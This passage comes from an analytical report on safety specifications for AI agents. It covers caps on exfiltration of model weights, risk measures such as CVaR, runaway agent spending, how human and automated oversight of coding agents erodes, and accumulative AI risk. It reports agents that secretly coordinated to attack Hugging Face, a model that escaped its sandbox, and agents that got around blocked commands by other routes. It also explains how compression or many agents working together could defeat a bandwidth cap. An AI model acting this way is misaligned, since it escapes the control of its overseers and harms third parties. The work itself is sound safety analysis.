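Completing an outside copy of a model's weights is a single event, but the copying takes time because the weights are large. If they take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and no more than 10 gigabytes a day can leave the developer's network, copying them takes at least 100 days.

Let cₜ be the amount of data that leaves on day t, and let W be the size of the smallest file from which someone could rebuild the model. If the network is the only way out, then

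Pr(outside copy by day n) ≤ Pr(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≥ W)

With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the total can't reach one terabyte before day 100, so until then the probability of an outside copy is zero. This holds for every policy, including that of a very capable agent trying to escape, as long as the agent can't bypass the cap.

The developer limits the total amount of a model's weights that can leave in order to prevent one event, the escape of a complete copy. The harm does not grow in proportion to that total, as it does when an agent wastes money and 90% of the budget is gone. Someone who holds 90% of the weights probably can't run the model, so most of the harm is still to come.

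After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted outgoing connections from its research clusters to approved destinations. According to its technical report, these connections are also subject to "volumetric detection", which presumably means alerts for unusual amounts of data. The report doesn't give a cap on the amount. Detection is weaker than a cap because it works only if someone reacts before the copy is complete. It can still be useful, and the AI Security Institute discovered its own incident after noticing unusual data transfers out of its systems.

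A cap also only buys time. A hundred days would have been ample for OpenAI, which took 12 to link its agents to the breach, but too short for Anthropic, which took at least six months to find its January incident. (Anthropic's tests ran on machines without access to its sensitive internal systems, so that delay didn't put its weights at risk.)

The time available may also be shorter than it looks. If an agent could compress the terabyte to a quarter of its size and still have a working model, it could send it in 25 days. A smaller model such as Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it would take less than six days. The cap also has to apply to all agents combined. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each could send 10 gigabytes a day, 700 agents could move a terabyte in under three and a half hours.

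Ordinary work also uses up the allowance. An agent that sends 9 gigabytes of harmless data a day will pass one terabyte in 112 days without having copied anything it shouldn't, so the running total can rule out a copy but can't confirm one. A cap of this size also doesn't protect anything small. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took one private file of 731 megabytes, which is less than a tenth of a day's allowance, and credentials take up almost no space.

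### Intrusions that add up

A model's weights only have to get out once, but an agent can enter and leave an outside system repeatedly. In the AI Security Institute's test, 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%) included at least one unsanctioned action, and the average across all runs was 0.16 actions per run, or 19 in total. A reachability specification would count 10 failures, regardless of how many actions each run contained. Measuring accumulated damage at one unit per action would give a total of 19.

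Modeling the damage as accumulating requires a weight for each intrusion, and using the same weight for all of them would be crude. According to OpenAI (2026), its models also got into four accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a separate case, which the company disclosed a day before the Hugging Face breach, in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Few people would call any of these actions a catastrophe, and using an account as a relay seems worse than only reading its contents.

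Intrusions can also come in bursts. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. Among 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. A forecast that treated the agents as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds of intrusions at once. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 1% chance of attacking, the expected number of attackers is 10, and more than 50 is almost impossible. If there is instead a 1% chance that one agent draws in all the others, and otherwise none attack, the expected number is still 10, but the chance of more than 50 is 1%.

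## Accumulated damage and resource drain

Some damage adds up over time, such as repeated intrusions or wasted money. A limit on this damage can apply to the average total, the chance of a large total, the average total over the worst runs, or the largest possible total. An agent can easily meet one of these limits and violate another.

### Four limits on a total

Two of the four limits on the accumulated cost C are already familiar. One caps its expected value, E[C] ≤ d, and the other caps the probability that it exceeds a threshold L, Pr(C > L) ≤ δ.

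Wachi and colleagues list more than 20 representative works that cap the expected total cost and two that limit the total in every run. One reason for the difference is that expected costs add up the same way as expected rewards, so a researcher can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and use much the same training methods as for reward alone.

According to Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, researchers in probabilistic verification mostly study the tail probability instead, which here is the probability that a run's losses exceed L. This measure ignores how far a run goes past L. Suppose one agent wastes $1,300 in 1% of runs, another wastes $1.3 million in 1% of runs, and neither wastes anything in the rest. If L is $1,200, both agents have a tail probability of 1%.

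Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average total over the worst fraction α of runs. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". A limit on it has the form

CVaR_α(C) ≤ L, where CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over s of { s + E[max(C − s, 0)] / α }

The minimum occurs when s is the total at which the worst fraction of runs begins. The formula then adds the average amount by which those runs exceed s. With α at 5%, the CVaR is $260 for the agent that occasionally wastes $1,300 and $260,000 for the one that occasionally wastes $1.3 million.

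The strictest requirement covers every run that has any chance of happening:

Pr(C ≤ L) = 1

Wachi and colleagues note that such requirements usually make an agent safer but worse at its task. Křetínský and Meggendorfer consider worst-case analysis unreasonably pessimistic for most models that involve chance, because it counts events such as a fair coin never landing heads.

Some of these limits imply others. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs (the CVaR) is at most L, then at most 5% of runs can exceed L. Otherwise the worst 5% would all be above L, and so would their average. A cap on the expected total guarantees much less. Because costs are never negative, an agent that wastes $1,000 on average can waste more than $1,200 in at most 83% of runs (1,000/1,200). Its CVaR can be as high as $20,000, which is 20 times the expected total.

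### Three agents that waste $1,000 on average

The steady agent is the coding agent from the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of wasting $10 on each of 1,000 tasks. An erratic agent has a 0.1% chance of wasting $1,000 on each task, perhaps by renting a large server and leaving it running. The third agent is the earlier variant that wastes $10 on every task in one deployment out of ten and nothing in the rest. All three waste $1,000 on average over 1,000 tasks.

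| | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Agent with occasional faulty deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of exceeding $1,200 | 1.7% | 26% | 10% |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs | about $1,200 | about $3,500 | $10,000 |
| Largest possible total | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A cap on the expected total can't distinguish between the three agents. The erratic agent is the most likely to exceed $1,200. The agent with faulty deployments has the highest CVaR, because whenever it goes wrong it wastes the full $10,000. The erratic agent has the largest possible total, but it would reach that total only by wasting $1,000 on every task, and even its chance of wasting more than $10,000 is only about 1 in 100 million.

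The erratic agent's CVaR, the average waste over the worst 5% of its runs, is about $3,460. About 1.9% of its runs waste $4,000 or more, and another 6.1% waste exactly $3,000, so the worst 5% consists of the first group and about half of the second. Averaging all the runs that waste at least $3,000 would give about $3,290, but those runs make up the worst 8%. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give a general definition of CVaR that splits tied runs in this way.

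Tail probabilities also depend heavily on where the limit is. At $900, the steady agent has an 84% chance of going over and the erratic agent has a 63% chance, whereas at $1,200 the erratic agent is the more likely to go over. The order changes because the steady agent almost always wastes close to $1,000, while the erratic agent wastes nothing in 37% of runs.

This can mislead a developer who tests both agents on 100 tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of wasting nothing in the trial, while the steady agent will waste about $100. The developer would probably choose the erratic agent, though both waste the same amount on average and the erratic agent's bad runs are much worse.

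The right limit depends on who pays. A large company with thousands of independent deployments can reasonably go by the expected total, because good and bad runs will largely cancel out. A small company with one deployment can't count on that. If it has a hard budget, a limit on the tail probability directly caps the chance of exceeding it. If every extra dollar hurts about as much as the last, CVaR is the better choice, because nobody has to pick a dollar figure at which waste becomes unacceptable. However, someone still has to choose what fraction of the worst runs to average over, and CVaR is harder to work with. Carpin and colleagues point out that the policy with the lowest CVaR may have to depend on what has already happened in the run.

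### How discounting hides slow harm

Many specifications also give later costs less weight, a practice called discounting. They multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1:

discounted total = c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + γ³·c₃ + …

Wachi and colleagues include a discount factor γ in their formulas for both the expected total damage and the total damage in every run. This keeps the total finite even if the agent never stops. With γ = 0.99, an agent that wastes $1 at every step forever has a discounted total of $100.

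The same discount factor nearly removes slow harm from the total. Since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066, damage at step 500 counts for about 0.7% of its size. Suppose one agent wastes $10 on each of its first 20 tasks and nothing after that, for a total of $200. Another wastes nothing on its first 500 tasks and $100 on each of the next 500, for a total of $50,000. With one step per task, their discounted totals are about $182 and $65, so a $100 cap on the discounted total would rule out the first agent and allow the second.

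A discounted limit of $1,200 would allow an agent that had done no damage so far to waste about $183,000 at step 500. The first few hundred steps carry 99% of the total weight, so the limit does little to restrict damage after that.

Discounting money over years makes sense because a company can earn interest on money it hasn't yet lost. That doesn't justify a discount factor of 0.99 per step for an agent that takes a step every minute, since the weight of a dollar would halve every 69 minutes. Raising the factor to 0.9999 only postpones the problem, because damage at step 50,000 would still count for about 0.7% as much as the same damage at the start.

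For tasks that end, Carpin and colleagues prefer the undiscounted total up to the end of the task. They argue that discounting is a poor fit because the work doesn't go on forever, and that a fixed horizon is too, because nobody knows beforehand how long the task will take. Their model has an absorbing state that means "finished", in which no further costs arise, so an absorbing state can be harmless. They assume that the agent has some chance of reaching this state whatever it does. Without that assumption, an agent could put off finishing for long enough to exceed any bound on the total. A real agent can get stuck retrying in a loop, so the assumption may fail unless somebody sets a time limit.

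For agents that run indefinitely, one can limit the long-run average cost per step:

limit, as n grows, of E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁] / n ≤ b

A long-run average gives every step the same weight, however late it comes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on the long-run average. For example, if the late-starting agent kept wasting $100 per task forever, its discounted total would rise to only about $66, but its long-run average would be $100 per task.

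Yu and colleagues give a method for learning to meet such a limit when the agent doesn't know in advance how its actions will affect the world. The total excess over the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the excess per step approaches zero. They describe it as the first computationally efficient method to achieve this rate in their broad class of MDPs. But their measure lets staying under the limit at one time make up for exceeding it at another, which is reasonable for a power bill but not for injuries. The effect of any single loss, even one of $50,000, on a long-run average also shrinks toward zero.

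### Agents that ran up large bills

Four cases from 2026 show how differently money can drain away.

The fastest case involved an accounting agent at a financial-services company. The security firm Mandiant documented it in a report covered by *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent came across a corrupted ledger entry, and the tool it used to format the entry failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to fix the problem, making over 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour and disrupting live transactions.

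In May, an AI agent assigned to scan DN42, a hobbyist network, rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the bill for 24 hours was $6,531, though a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

The largest loss was at Amazon itself, which spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records with products in its store, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*. The job went 860% over budget and failed, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. Two other projects overran by about $541,000 and $134,000. Some of these projects may not have involved agents that chose their own actions, but the costs built up in the same way.

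*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the smallest case. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, discovered that his AI agent had wasted $1,000 in one weekend on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. He found the loss annoying but not a great deal of money.

| Case | Cost | Time | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
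| Accounting agent | about $50,000 | under an hour | over $50,000 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | 24 hours | about $270 |
| Amazon's matching job | $1.8 million | about five months | about $500 |
| Maxio's agent | $1,000 | a weekend | about $20 |

It is sensible to limit both the rate of spending and the total, because neither limit alone would have worked well for both the accounting agent and the Amazon job. A cap of $5,000 an hour would have stopped the accounting agent within about six minutes at its average rate, but the Amazon job would probably never have reached it. A cap on the total at Amazon's original budget, which the overrun implies was about $190,000, would have stopped the Amazon job after about 16 days if it spent money evenly, but the accounting agent would have taken nearly four hours to reach it at its average rate.

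A limit also works only if someone measures the cost in time to stop the agent. Cloud bills lag about a day behind an agent's spending, according to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, InfoQ, 2026). In a day, the accounting agent could have spent $1.2 million. Wiggers recommends giving agents accounts that can't rent expensive servers. Churchill recommends checking the running total before each paid action and halting the agent if the action would take the total over the limit.

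AWS later cut the DN42 bill by 71%, from $6,531 to $1,894. Accumulated cost can't fall, because each step's cost is zero or more, so a specification has no simple way to include refunds. The cautious approach is to count the full bill when the agent rents the servers, since the refund depends on AWS's goodwill.

Nobody can estimate a tail probability or a CVaR from these cases, because they made the news for being unusual and there is no count of the agents that stayed within budget. But they suggest that an agent can waste far more than the steady agent's $10. A developer who knows only an agent's average waste therefore has reason to doubt that its bad runs will be close to that average.

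### Drains with and without an end point

Some resource drains lead to an irreversible bad state. Suppose a research group has $10,000 for computing, has no way to get more, and needs $4,000 to finish a project. If its agent wastes $3,000, the group can still finish. Once the waste passes $6,000, the group can't finish, whatever the agent does next. Having too little money left to finish is therefore an absorbing bad state, and the group enters it before the account is empty. A reachability specification can limit the probability of entering this state, just as it can limit the probability of deleting a database.

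The same account also automatically meets the strictest of the four limits, because the agent can't waste more than $10,000 in any run. A catastrophe can therefore still happen when the damage stays within a firm limit.

The four cases above seem to have had no such end point. Maxio's agent had a wallet that could run out, but Churchill (2026) reports in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 each time it was empty. An empty wallet was therefore neither an absorbing state nor a particularly bad one. The agent could have wasted $2,000 or $20,000, and any limit along the way would have been as arbitrary as the steady agent's $1,200.

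Whether a resource drain ends in a bad state can depend on who pays. The operator of the DN42 agent had to ask the community for donations to cover the bill. A bill of $6,531 could itself be a bad state for someone with $6,000 in savings and no credit, but Amazon could absorb a loss nearly 300 times as large.

A hard spending limit, like the one Churchill recommends for the accounting agent, creates an artificial end point. It caps total spending in every run, as long as the agent can't raise the limit or spend money that doesn't count toward it. But if the agent stops halfway through correcting a ledger, the half-corrected ledger may be worse than the waste the limit prevents. In that case, the specification should also list a half-corrected ledger as a bad state.

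Computing power and shared capacity usually become available again after an agent uses them. A monthly allowance renews on the first of the month, and a crowded server speeds up once the agent stops. The harm from using shared capacity also depends on how much other people are using. If a system can handle 100 requests a second and other users need 80, an agent can send 20 without doing harm, but sending 40 delays other people's work. The MDP state therefore has to include other users' demand. Overload leads to an end point if it crashes the system and destroys unsaved work, but not if it only slows everyone down.

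Staff time is different because it can't be recovered. At 30 seconds each, the 1,904 approval prompts from Waghmare and Sufi's gate would take about 16 hours. Losing any one of those hours wouldn't be a catastrophe, so irreversibility alone isn't enough to define a useful bad state. A deadline can define one, because a team that loses enough hours will miss it. Without a deadline, the loss keeps growing. Some of the lost time belongs to the people who check the agent's work, so the drain can also weaken oversight.

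## Erosion of oversight and the chance of sudden catastrophe

When people check an agent's actions less often or less carefully than they used to, oversight gets worse, but it isn't obvious what is accumulating. Wasted money can be added up, but a reviewer can approve a thousand prompts without reading them and do no damage if all the actions were harmless. Approving a single unread prompt can also lead to the loss of a company's database. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask a person for permission before they act.

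### How many dangerous commands reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

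The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic's automated check, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful, caught 89% of the same commands (937). Adding the testers to the check would have raised this only to 89.6%, since they blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that it missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start.

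Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default for most of its subscribers, in place of asking them to approve each action. The comparison may make the check look better than it is, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if something went wrong. The check also did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded there that the check is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

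Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, because most commands are safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The earlier post gives the figure as 93%. The increase could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands. Users seem to read some of what Claude shows them, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

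Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, for example by permitting any program written in Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

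### Declining oversight or a change of method

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had given a more favorable account of how people supervise agents. Newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

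Anthropic favors the interpretation that people switch from approving each action in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The other interpretation is that people stop checking.

The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for a change of method, but it has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Interruptions also aren't mainly about danger, since users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change Claude Code's default setting, which then required approval for each action.

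Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This counts against the idea that people make up for fewer approvals with other checks. Developers who were careful in one area weren't reliably careful in another either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

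These are self-reports from volunteers, so they are better evidence of how habits go together than of how common each habit is. The survey also offers some support for a change of method, since 57% of developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers' behavior rather than asking them about it. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, when they also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

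Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains why reviewers approved more changes and commented less. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. However, a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better, so the drop in comments doesn't rule out well-founded trust. The study had no direct measure of code quality, and developers updated the agents while it was running. But the rise in approvals tracked how many reviews a person had done much more closely than it tracked the date, which is hard to explain by better code alone.

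Another reason approval rates are weak evidence of trust is that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, as noted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit.

The evidence suggests that people look less closely at individual actions as they get used to an agent. It is less clear that they catch fewer problems overall, because neither of Anthropic's studies measured how many dangerous actions people stop by watching and interrupting. This probably depends on how fast the harm happens. Someone who glanced at Amazon's matching job once a week could have stopped it months earlier, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Watching and interrupting can limit damage that builds up slowly, but it is a poor substitute for requiring approval first when one quick action can't be undone.

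### What a missed command does to the hazard

One can describe the effect of oversight with two numbers. Let r be the probability that the agent attempts a catastrophic action on a given task, and let k be the catch rate, the share of those attempts that a reviewer or an automated check stops. The hazard on that task is then

h = r · (1 − k)

The coding agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of destroying data if nobody checks its actions. With a check, the chance of losing data over 1,000 tasks depends on the catch rate as follows.

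| Share of dangerous actions caught | Hazard per million tasks | Chance of data loss over 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 9.1% |
| 17% | 83 | 8.0% |
| 79% | 21 | 2.1% |
| 89% | 11 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

Anthropic measured a decline from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that its testers stopped. This raises the hazard by only about 14%, because the testers were already letting most of these commands through. A fall from 89% to 79% is smaller in percentage points but nearly doubles the hazard, since the share that gets through rises from 11% to 21%. A fall from 99% to 89% multiplies the hazard by 11.

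One objection to this way of counting is that, for a given agent, each percentage point of catch rate prevents the same number of disasters, wherever it falls on the scale. By that measure, a drop from 17% to 5% (12 points) is slightly worse than a drop from 89% to 79% (10 points).

But companies don't give every agent the same powers, and they are likely to allow riskier work when they trust the checks. Anthropic presents its automated check as a way to leave agents running for hours. Suppose two companies each accept a 1% chance of losing data over 1,000 tasks. The first relies on reviewers who catch 17% of dangerous actions, so it can only use an agent that attempts one about 1.2 times in 100,000 tasks. The second relies on a check that catches 89%, so it can use an agent that attempts one about 9 times in 100,000 tasks. If the reviewers' catch rate falls to 5%, the first company's risk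 rises from 1% to 1.1%. If the check's catch rate falls to 79%, the second company's risk rises from 1% to 1.9%, and if the check stops working altogether, the risk rises to 8.7%. Erosion therefore matters most where oversight was good and companies relied on it.

The formula leaves out what an agent does after a refusal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the review of agents that harmed users' files, describes agents that were blocked from using one command and used another to get the same result. If an agent makes three attempts at a dangerous action, each with an independent 89% chance of being caught, at least one has a 30% chance of getting through. With a catch rate of 79%, the chance is 51%. Anthropic limits repeated attempts by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session.

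The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer can see. In an example from the same review, an agent asks to build a project, and a malicious component hidden in the project reads the user's private keys. The permission prompt shows only an ordinary build command. A reviewer who reads every word would still approve it, so better information may help more than greater effort. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest types of action, such as running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people review better when they have something concrete to look at.

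### Why lapses are the wrong thing to add up

A model could treat erosion as accumulated damage by counting 1 − k as the damage from each task, so that weaker oversight adds more, and limiting the total. This would work fairly well if the agent had the same probability r of attempting something catastrophic on every task, because r times the total would be approximately the probability of a catastrophe, as long as that probability was small.

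In practice, some tasks are far more dangerous than others. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a week. It spends one week writing documentation, with a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of attempting something catastrophic, and another week moving a live database, with a 1 in 1,000 chance per task. The check catches 89% of dangerous actions in one week and 79% in the other. The total damage from the lapses is the same whichever week has the weaker check. But the chance of catastrophe is about 1.1% if the check is weaker in the documentation week, and about 2.1% if it is weaker in the database week.

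The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to worry about the second pattern. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action surveyed.

Multiplying each lapse by the danger of the task could correct for this. Each task would then count as r(1 − k), which is the hazard, so the specification would limit the probability of a bad state after all.

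Erosion of oversight also differs from accumulated damage because people can repair it. When a Claude Code user switches to the automated check, the software immediately suspends the user's broad permission rules, which may have built up over months. The rules return if the user switches back. A total of past lapses would not fall after this repair, even though those lapses no longer matter if no harm got through in the meantime.

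Better tools can also make oversight less tiring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. YoloFS helps only with changes to files, so it does not address leaks.

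Some losses of oversight may be permanent. An agent could turn off logging or change its own permissions, though Anthropic's check blocks both by default. The extreme case is Cotra's hidden group of agents inside an AI company, if the staff could never restore control. A specification should name that outcome as a bad state, but a reviewer becoming less careful is still far from it.

Erosion of oversight does most of its harm by allowing events that better oversight would have stopped, such as a deleted database or an escaped model. A specification should list those events as bad states, and its world model should let the rate at which oversight catches them change over time. The probability of avoiding every bad state is still the product of the survival probabilities for each task, but the hazard may differ between tasks.

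### When unrepaired damage raises the hazard

A reviewer's careless approval may leave a security flaw in a company's software or a password in a public file, and nothing happens until someone finds it. These unnoticed mistakes accumulate and make a sudden catastrophe more likely.

Let Dₜ be the stock of damage that nobody has repaired by step t. A simple model is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + new damage − repairs

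hₜ = h₀ + a · Dₜ

where hₜ is the hazard at step t, h₀ is the hazard with no damage, and a is the extra hazard from each unit of damage.

Suppose a coding agent adds one security flaw to a company's software each week. Each unfixed flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of letting an attacker permanently destroy the company's records, and there is no other source of danger. In one version nobody fixes any flaws, and in the other the staff fix half of the existing flaws each week.

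| | Chance of losing the records within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| No flaws fixed | 12% | 42% |
| Half of the existing flaws fixed each week | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The agent creates the same number of flaws in both versions, 52 in a year and 104 in two, so a limit on the total number created would apply equally to both. The risk differs only because of how long each flaw remains. Without repairs, doubling the time more than triples the risk, because later weeks are more dangerous than earlier ones.

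The loss would still come without much warning. Even after two years without repairs, the hazard is only about 1% a week. A company that had gone those two years without an incident might reasonably feel safe, although it would have been lucky to get that far. The total cost of past incidents would be zero until the week the attacker got in.

In this model, worse oversight can raise the hazard because reviewers miss more of the actions that are immediately catastrophic and more of the flaws that add to the stock. Restoring the catch rate fixes only the first problem, because the existing flaws stay in the software until someone goes back and finds them.

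Reliability engineers, who study how and when machines fail, have long used models of this kind. They distinguish wear, which builds up gradually, from shocks, such as a power surge. In *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014), a shock can destroy a machine outright, raise the rate at which it fails, or add to its deterioration. The model includes several older ones as special cases, and they make very different claims about past damage:

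- In an extreme shock model, only a fatal shock causes failure. The machine is as good as new after every shock it survives.
- In a cumulative damage model, shocks add up, and the machine fails when the total reaches a threshold.
- In a third kind, each shock permanently raises the failure rate, so the machine can fail at any time but becomes more likely to as shocks accumulate.

An agent that might delete a database fits the extreme shock model, and a research group that runs out of money fits the cumulative damage model. Unrepaired security flaws fit the third model, in which damage raises the chance of a sudden catastrophe, except that people can still fix the flaws. The choice of model affects where to set a limit on damage. If there is a threshold, damage below it is harmless, and a limit just short of it is enough. If each flaw raises the hazard, no amount of damage is entirely safe,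 and the right limit depends on how much risk the company will accept and for how long.

A shock can also speed up later wear. *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (2019) sets two thresholds for the size of a shock. A shock above the higher threshold breaks the machine immediately, while a shock above only the lower one leaves it running but makes it deteriorate faster. An agent that disabled a company's security scanner would have an effect similar to the smaller shock, because nothing would break that day but flaws would build up faster afterward.

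Engineers can estimate the numbers in these models by running many identical machines until they fail. Nobody can do that with companies, and the figure above of 1 in 10,000 per flaw is invented. The model is still useful for identifying what to measure: how quickly damage appears, how quickly people repair it, and how much each unrepaired piece adds to the hazard.

### The same pattern at the scale of society

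An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most discussion of this risk from AI concerns a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

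Her illustration is set in 2040, after AI has flooded public debate with fakes, made cyberattacks easier, extended surveillance and put many people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society might have survived the same attack. In the model above, the lost resilience is the stock of damage and the cyberattack is the shock.

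The hardest objection to answer is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilization, citing COVID-19 as an example of how a crisis in one region can quickly become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker one to expect it to be permanent. Economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, and connected countries can also help each other recover. Calling the collapse an absorbing state would require a separate argument that nobody could rebuild afterward.

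Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how the feedback loops interact. She sees the complexity of the hypothesis as an advantage because it gives people a reason to monitor how harms combine, and she calls for simulations to develop it further. Until someone works out the thresholds and interactions, the hypothesis describes one way catastrophe could happen but doesn't give a probability to put in a specification.

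Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes in more detail how one harm could make another worse. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The second claim depends mainly on society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Frequent emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people might be able to shield themselves from the damage and so have less reason to act, and disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. Each of these would leave society less able to deal with the next harm. As with a falling catch rate, the danger could grow even if shocks didn't become more frequent,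 because society would stop fewer of them.

Bales's version can end with or without a sudden event. In one possible outcome, a few governments, companies or people gain so much power that nobody can take it back. In another, people hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time until humans no longer steer society. Either could become permanent without a sudden collapse. A third outcome, a takeover by AI systems, could be sudden, and Bales argues that a society already weakened in these ways would be less able to prevent it.

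The argument's main weakness is that it largely sets aside factors that could reduce the risk. AI might help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, or make governments more capable. Harms can also offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones. Bales acknowledges all of this, but replies that he is describing how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

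That reply is fair for his limited claim, but it doesn't show that the hazard is rising. In the software example, with the same stream of flaws, the chance of disaster over two years was 42% without repairs and 2% with them. Estimating the hazard for society would require counting repairs as carefully as harms.

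## Rewriting accumulated damage as a bad state

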